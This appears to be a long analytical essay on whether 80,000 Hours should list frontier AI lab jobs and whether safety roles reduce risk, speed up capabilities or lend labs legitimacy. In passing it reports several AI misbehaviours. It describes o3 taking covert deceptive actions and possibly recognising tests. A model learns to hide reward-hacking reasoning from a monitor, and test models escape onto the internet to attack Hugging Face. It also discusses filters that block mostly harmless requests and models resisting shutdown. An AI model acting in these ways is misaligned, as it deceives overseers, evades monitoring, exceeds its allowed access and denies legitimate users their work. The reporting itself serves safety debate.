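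Neel Nanda welcomed the August text but thought Barnes had linked to the wrong news story, a *Washington Post* article about clauses that stopped employees from talking to regulators. Nanda would have chosen Kelsey Piper's report on the threats to employees' equity, because that is what he would warn a friend about. He added that OpenAI seemed to have since released most people from those agreements.

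A warning also has to be visible. Linda Linsefors looked for the disclaimer on 24 July and could not find it.

### How to recognise a real safety job

Barnes's defence of the research listings works only if the charity can tell safety work from capabilities work that is labelled as safety. Raemon asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI used the name "alignment" for jobs that did nothing for safety.

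Raemon used a current vacancy for a researcher on the Alignment Science team as a test case. The duties included writing code to train models, running experiments and building interfaces for people who supply data. The advertisement was for someone who wanted to keep powerful AI under human control, but also to push forward what language models can do. Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that the role was closer to a capabilities job with some lip service to alignment.

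Barnes thought Raemon had left out the most useful part of the advertisement, the description of the team. The team, Alignment Science, was looking for ways to make AI systems follow human intentions even when they become too capable for people to supervise directly. Barnes had been moving towards judging whole teams. He was happy to send people to Alignment Science and to Preparedness, which studies catastrophic risks from frontier models. He was less sure about Safety Systems, where safety work might blend into product work. He also said he left out some OpenAI jobs that seemed related to safety because he wasn't confident they were focused on it.

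He would not put a probability on any of this, but he did not expect the team descriptions to be outright lies. He gave two kinds of evidence that would count against listing a team's jobs:

- The team publishes no relevant safety research within about a year.
- OpenAI rewrites the team's stated goal so that it has less to do with safety.

Outsiders can check both, which makes them more reliable than a job title. But they are slow, since a team could recruit from the board for a year before failing the first. They also miss the failure that started the dispute, because a team can publish good safety research and keep its stated goal but still not get the computing power its company promised.

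Raemon's main objection was that a dishonest team description is only one possible problem. A team that works on today's models and calls this alignment may be learning things that will help control much more powerful systems. It may also sincerely believe this and be wrong, or the company may simply like the publicity. The team's description could be the same in all three cases, and in the second it would be honest. Raemon thought a careers charity had to form its own opinion of the work before recommending it.

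A commenter on LessWrong argued that a job was a real safety job only if any qualified person who took it would advance safety faster than capabilities, and put the chance that OpenAI had such a job at about zero. Another reader asked whether this meant that OpenAI had no researchers working on catastrophic risk or that their work was bad. The reader found the first claim implausible because OpenAI had recently published papers on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding out what a model represents internally, and on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people struggle to check. The reader also thought that people who joined to do such research had generally not ended up on product or capabilities work against their will.

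Another commenter under the LessWrong copy was about 55% confident that a safety job advertised by OpenAI had much to do with existential safety, and perhaps 25% confident that it produced more existential safety than harm. The 55% applied to jobs like the Alignment Science one, and the commenter would have gone higher for a job explicitly on superalignment. If only real safety jobs can do net good, a real one has a 25 in 55 chance of doing so, or about 45%. On these estimates, the odds would be slightly against taking a job even if every mislabelled one could be identified.

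The best reply to the sceptics was that published research can be useful outside the company that paid for it. If a job mostly consists of developing and publishing techniques to reduce existential risk, it is reasonable to call it a safety job even if OpenAI never uses the results. The commenter with the demanding standard partly accepted this, and admitted confusing useful safety research with making OpenAI's own products safer. They still expected the line between safety and capabilities to blur in practice, because employees have many reasons to go along with the boss when a case is unclear.

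### The revised review

The review that Koehler announced on 30 August 2024 was closer to Mowshowitz's position than Hilton's had been. Hilton had thought many capabilities jobs were fine and named a few kinds to avoid. Koehler wrote that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies probably speed up progress towards dangerous systems. Unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company, the jobs to avoid now included most research and engineering on more powerful models, as well as sales, communications, human resources and operations.

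Koehler also largely agreed with Mowshowitz that the labs are short of talent, citing their high salaries and fast recruitment. Expert 8's conference calculation appeared in a footnote, where Koehler wrote that the charity was wary of this kind of argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

80,000 Hours calls it a "pretty reasonable" rule of thumb to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up AI progress, but doesn't treat the rule as decisive. It still considers lab jobs among the best sources of career capital for AI safety, although it now gives more space to government institutes, nonprofits and universities as alternatives.

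The new text also includes some of the information that Mowshowitz wanted applicants to have. Koehler describes the board's attempt to fire Altman, the computing promise, the resignations and the non-disparagement agreements. Koehler also warns that the charity has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles instead.

One reader, Pivocajs, thought the summary at the top was still too easy to misread, because people who consider themselves smart and moral would assume the warnings were for somebody else. Pivocajs suggested telling readers to err on the side of not joining, or saying that the charity wouldn't recommend these jobs to 95% of the people who could get one.

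### The board's policy since then

80,000 Hours kept OpenAI jobs on its job board. In October 2024, someone asked in a LessWrong post what more OpenAI would have to do before 80,000 Hours stopped advertising the company's vacancies.

Later, after the charity had shifted its focus towards AGI, Geoffrey Miller, a persistent critic of the labs, complained that the board listed dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including capabilities work and lobbying. Barnes replied, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, that "our policy is to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies", and asked which listings Miller meant. Miller named none in his reply, and argued instead that safety research at these companies is pointless if nobody can align a superintelligent system.

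Barnes ruled out two other justifications for listing a job. The charity would not post a job it considered harmful in the hope that its own reader would do less harm than the next applicant, which he called "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also would not post a job in which a person could do good only by doing the work badly. It might post one in which the average recruit makes the world worse but a reader of the board would make it better, though Barnes could not think of an example.

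80,000 Hours' job board policy now includes much of what Mowshowitz argued for on the organization's podcast. This is a clear change from February 2024, when Hilton defended listing non-safety jobs. People could still disagree about which jobs the policy allows, because "capabilities" is narrower than "non-safety". An operations job that supports a safety team could still be listed, and someone has to decide which research counts as safety.

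The board also still mixes jobs that do good directly with jobs that build career capital. Barnes does not think the charity hides this, because a "Career development" tag marks the career capital jobs and the board's FAQ explains both reasons for listing jobs. The critic who ran the Twitter poll on this problem disagrees. The critic had considered it mostly resolved in 2023, but added a note to the original post on 20 August 2026 saying, without examples, that the board looked misleading again.

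## Whether safety roles reduce risk, speed up AI or lend legitimacy

80,000 Hours now excludes capabilities roles at frontier labs from its job board, and Mowshowitz accepts safety roles that a candidate has checked. Both positions assume that a real safety job reduces risk. Some critics doubt this, arguing that safety research also makes models more powerful or easier to sell, that safety staff have little say in what a lab does, and that employing them makes a reckless company look responsible.

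### Safety research that improves the product

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model fresh from its main training only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Engineers turn it into an assistant in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
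3. A second model learns to predict the rankings.
4. Engineers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

This makes the model better behaved and much more useful. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested the method at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model was far better at doing what people asked, though it was no more knowledgeable than GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT.

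A commenter on Raemon's LessWrong post thought RLHF researchers had probably brought ChatGPT's release forward, leaving less time for research that has to be done in sequence. A reply added that policy plans had lost time too. But someone who thinks technical research is hopelessly behind might accept the lost time, because ChatGPT also alerted the public to AI earlier.

Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that imitating good examples already worked nearly as well commercially, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected any accidental speedup from safety researchers to be small, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to accelerate it. He thought researchers had to get simple human feedback working before they could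 study what happens when people can no longer judge a model's actions.

The claim that others would have developed RLHF is convincing, since every lab wanted a chatbot that followed instructions. But it doesn't establish how much later they would have done so, and the delay matters to anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues looked for a similar overlap in safety tests. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score, then checked how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score across models. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

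A lab can therefore improve its TruthfulQA score just by building a more capable model, then present the result as safety progress. This is a good reason to distrust some safety claims, but it doesn't show that safety researchers make models more capable, because the effect of capability on safety scores could explain the whole correlation.

Some later safety research has less obvious spillover into capabilities than RLHF. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models to reason about a written rule against deception before acting. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% after it, though part of the drop may have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested. The training was not meant to help o3 solve harder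 problems, but it could make AI agents easier to sell, because companies prefer agents that don't deceive them.

How much customers pay for such improvements is uncertain. In an August 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz pointed to two OpenAI models that sold well despite bad behaviour. GPT-4o flattered its users, and some demanded its return after OpenAI withdrew it. People used o3 even though it lied, because it was smarter than the alternatives. He thinks that reliability partly explains Anthropic's success, but that customers care more about capability.

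If he is right, work on honesty brings in less money for the next model than the RLHF story suggests. Labs would also have less commercial reason to do it, which would make a researcher who insists on it more valuable.

### Whether labs need to use the research

One researcher argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that safety projects should be judged by how much they advance capabilities relative to safety, not by whether they advance capabilities at all, because nearly all useful safety work does. For example, an honest model is usually a better product, but the researcher thought it would be silly for everyone to avoid working on deception for that reason.

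The other person in the exchange wanted safety researchers to keep their results private, especially from frontier labs. The researcher replied that the work matters only if labs use it, and that seeing a method in a real product often reveals its flaws. The researcher also thought a group that worked in secret and revealed its safety plan at the last minute would be unlikely to succeed.

That reply is persuasive for training methods, which have no effect until someone uses them to train a model. It is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, whose results can also lead a government to act. Labs can also use research done elsewhere. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a lab's safety team, argues both sides. It points out that insiders have a shorter route to influence because their managers are supposed to persuade the people who build the models,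 while outsiders have to hope that those people read their work. But most promising safety research programmes began outside the labs, including AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

An applicant can therefore ask whether a project needs unreleased models or very large amounts of computing power. If it needs neither, the argument that labs must use safety research is a weak reason to do the project at a lab.

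### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

Barnes had said he would reconsider listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its goal to focus less on safety.

OpenAI clearly passed the first test in 2025. Besides the work on deception, it published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao et al., 2025), which showed that one model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading the other's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the cheating model for reasoning that revealed the cheating, it learned to hide that reasoning and often kept cheating, which is a useful warning for all labs.

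The second test is harder to apply, because OpenAI has kept reorganising the teams. In February 2026, according to Gizmodo, it dissolved its Mission Alignment team and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same month, after OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now placed safety under a research lead twice in less than two years.

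Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that demands on safety were rising because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often. If models come out faster, safety staff have good reason to work closely with the people training them. But Glaese is now responsible both for advancing the models and for the people who might want to delay them. An outsider can't tell from the new reporting lines which responsibility will take priority when the two conflict.

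Preparedness was one of the teams Barnes was happy to send people to in 2024. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agree that different senior staff now handle biological risks and cyber risks. OpenAI says these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

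OpenAI could pass both of Barnes's tests while nobody had enough time or authority to judge a model's risks as a whole. An applicant would learn more by asking who makes that judgement and whether that person can stop a release.

The leadership has also changed repeatedly. An earlier head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to an internship on a healthcare team at OpenAI. The AI newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI had meanwhile put all safety governance under a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job.

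In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained. The figure is his estimate, and he was a critic of the company.

People leave companies for many reasons, and a list of departures doesn't show who replaced them. The turnover still matters to anyone who follows Mowshowitz's advice to check a safety job before taking it, because even a carefully vetted team and its leader may be gone within a year.

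### Whether safety staff change what a lab does

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that a new employee may shift a team's views but will find it much harder to shift the company's. The record supports this, although safety staff have sometimes affected releases.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements and user trials looked good, as the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It withdrew the update within days and, after this public embarrassment, promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future releases.

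Anthropic's clearest success came a month later, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters for dangerous requests. It took these measures, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), because its staff could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make biological or similar weapons. The filters have a downside for Anthropic because they also block legitimate scientists. Mowshowitz, speaking to The Cognitive Revolution, defended the company's broad biological filters even assuming that more than 99% of blocked requests are harmless.

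A safety team can enforce a lab's rules only while the lab keeps them, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before the same release. The change meant the company no longer had to stop theft by some employees with access to systems that handle the model.

Safety staff at Google DeepMind helped extend the company's written policy in September 2025 to cover models that might resist correction or shutdown. But that March, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report, as Wiggers (2025) described in *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*. Although Google called the first version experimental, the public was using it before outside experts had a report to examine.

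OpenAI had a much more serious failure in 2026. During a test of hacking ability, its models escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's carelessness surprised Mowshowitz more than the models' behaviour did. The company had not properly cut the test off from the internet, and nobody looked at it for a week. A competent safety engineer might have prevented this, which is an argument for taking such a job. But the failure also raises the question of whether OpenAI gives its safety engineers enough time and authority to prevent such failures.

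Labs can also influence safety staff in less visible ways than overruling them. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) listed him among people there who had trouble over research they wanted to publish. A commenter under Raemon's post expected safety work to blur into capabilities work and described how this might happen. In the commenter's account, an employee who objects to a borderline task has to be sure it will never help safety, when the better question is how much it is likely to help, and junior staff can refuse only so many times.

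Another commenter had heard that OpenAI staff were pressed to make their safety work useful for products, perhaps by improving the model's content filters. Someone else thought this was unlikely in the alignment job under discussion, because a different team did most of that work. None of the commenters gave figures for how often safety researchers end up doing product work.

### The lab's reputation

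The argument that safety roles lend labs legitimacy comes mainly from critics other than Mowshowitz. In July 2024 he complained that the job board failed to warn applicants, which would be a fault even if the board did nothing for a lab's image.

One critic asked Hilton whether 80,000 Hours' recommendations had a halo effect, in which the charity's reputation for wanting to do good passes to the labs it recommends. Elizabeth, who had questioned the purpose of the OpenAI listings, thought disclaimers could not prevent this and might even make the job look better, since readers would assume a charity must have an excellent reason for listing something so dangerous.

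Critics made the same complaint about the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has interviewed lab staff. One defender said that listeners take an invitation to mean that a guest is interesting, not that the charity approves of the guest's employer. A critic replied that the show sends guests its questions in advance and lets them remove answers, which gives a company's publicity staff a chance to shape the interview.

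A commenter under Raemon's post extended the argument from the charity to the jobs themselves by comparing AI labs to the oil company BP. If BP hires an environmental manager to clean up spills and protect people near its drilling sites, the work is good in itself, but it also improves BP's image, which makes strict regulation less likely and helps BP keep selling oil. The commenter thought that safety researchers' work on today's models similarly reduces visible harm, so governments see less need for strict laws, and makes the models more profitable, so more money goes into building AGI.

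The person who replied agreed that all of these effects were possible, and guessed that it was bad policy to recommend either job. But they didn't think the analogy settled anything, because it is just as hard to say whether the good outweighs the harm at BP as at an AI lab. That seems right, since the analogy explains how a good job could do harm but doesn't help us estimate how much.

A survey could test part of the argument by measuring how many readers take a job listing as approval of the company. One forum commenter said he would think better of the charity's approach if fewer than 10% did. The 2023 Twitter poll did not cover this. Measuring whether safety staff weaken regulation would be much harder, because researchers would need to know what laws governments would have passed without those staff.

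Safety staff can also damage a lab's reputation. When they resign in protest, they draw attention to its failures, and a former OpenAI employee has testified to a US Senate committee about AI safety. But how much they say depends on their contracts and their willingness to risk their careers, so their criticism may not offset years of good publicity.

A critic in another forum discussion argued that lab jobs shield the labs from scrutiny within effective altruism. The critic said that so many effective altruists work at Anthropic that the movement has become reluctant to oppose it. Others replied that members do criticise Anthropic. Both sides gave examples, but neither measured whether people with friends at the company are less critical of it.

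The argument that safety roles lend labs legitimacy is stronger against a careers charity than against one applicant. When a researcher turns down a safety job, the lab can hire another and keep nearly all of the good publicity. But if 80,000 Hours publicly stopped listing a lab's jobs because of the lab's conduct, thousands of people who trust the charity would hear about the problem.

### Career capital when AI may soon do the research

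Forecasts of very fast progress weaken the case for the plan Wiblin defended, which is to build skills in a capabilities job and later move to safety. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, someone who took a capabilities job in January 2027 and stayed for three years would move to safety after such AI had arrived.

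In the most favourable case of the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the capabilities job raised the lab's capabilities effort by 0.25%. The later safety job was worth 0.75%, after allowing for the chance that the person never switched or never found a useful post. If there is also a 60% chance that AI replaces human safety researchers before the switch, and the person's safety work would then be worth nothing, the expected gain falls to 0.3%, slightly more than the 0.25% harm. If the chance is above two thirds, the plan does more harm than good even in this case.

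One answer is that young people should plan for slower progress, because they can do little if AGI arrives within a year or two. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that spending on computing power and research staff could not keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030, so progress would probably slow if AI had not transformed the world by then. Planning for slower progress is a good reason to do a PhD or work at an ordinary software company, but a weaker reason to do frontier capabilities work, which also does harm if progress is fast, when there is least time to prepare.

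Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon make current safety jobs more attractive, as long as the lab lets people do the work. Outside research has less time to reach the labs, and some people want safety-minded staff inside a company when it first builds a catastrophically dangerous model. Mowshowitz is especially worried about that period. He told The Cognitive Revolution that large-scale automation of AI research would be one reason for him to start advocating a global pause. A graduate who joins a lab in 2027 hoping to influence how it handles that period would probably still be junior when it began.
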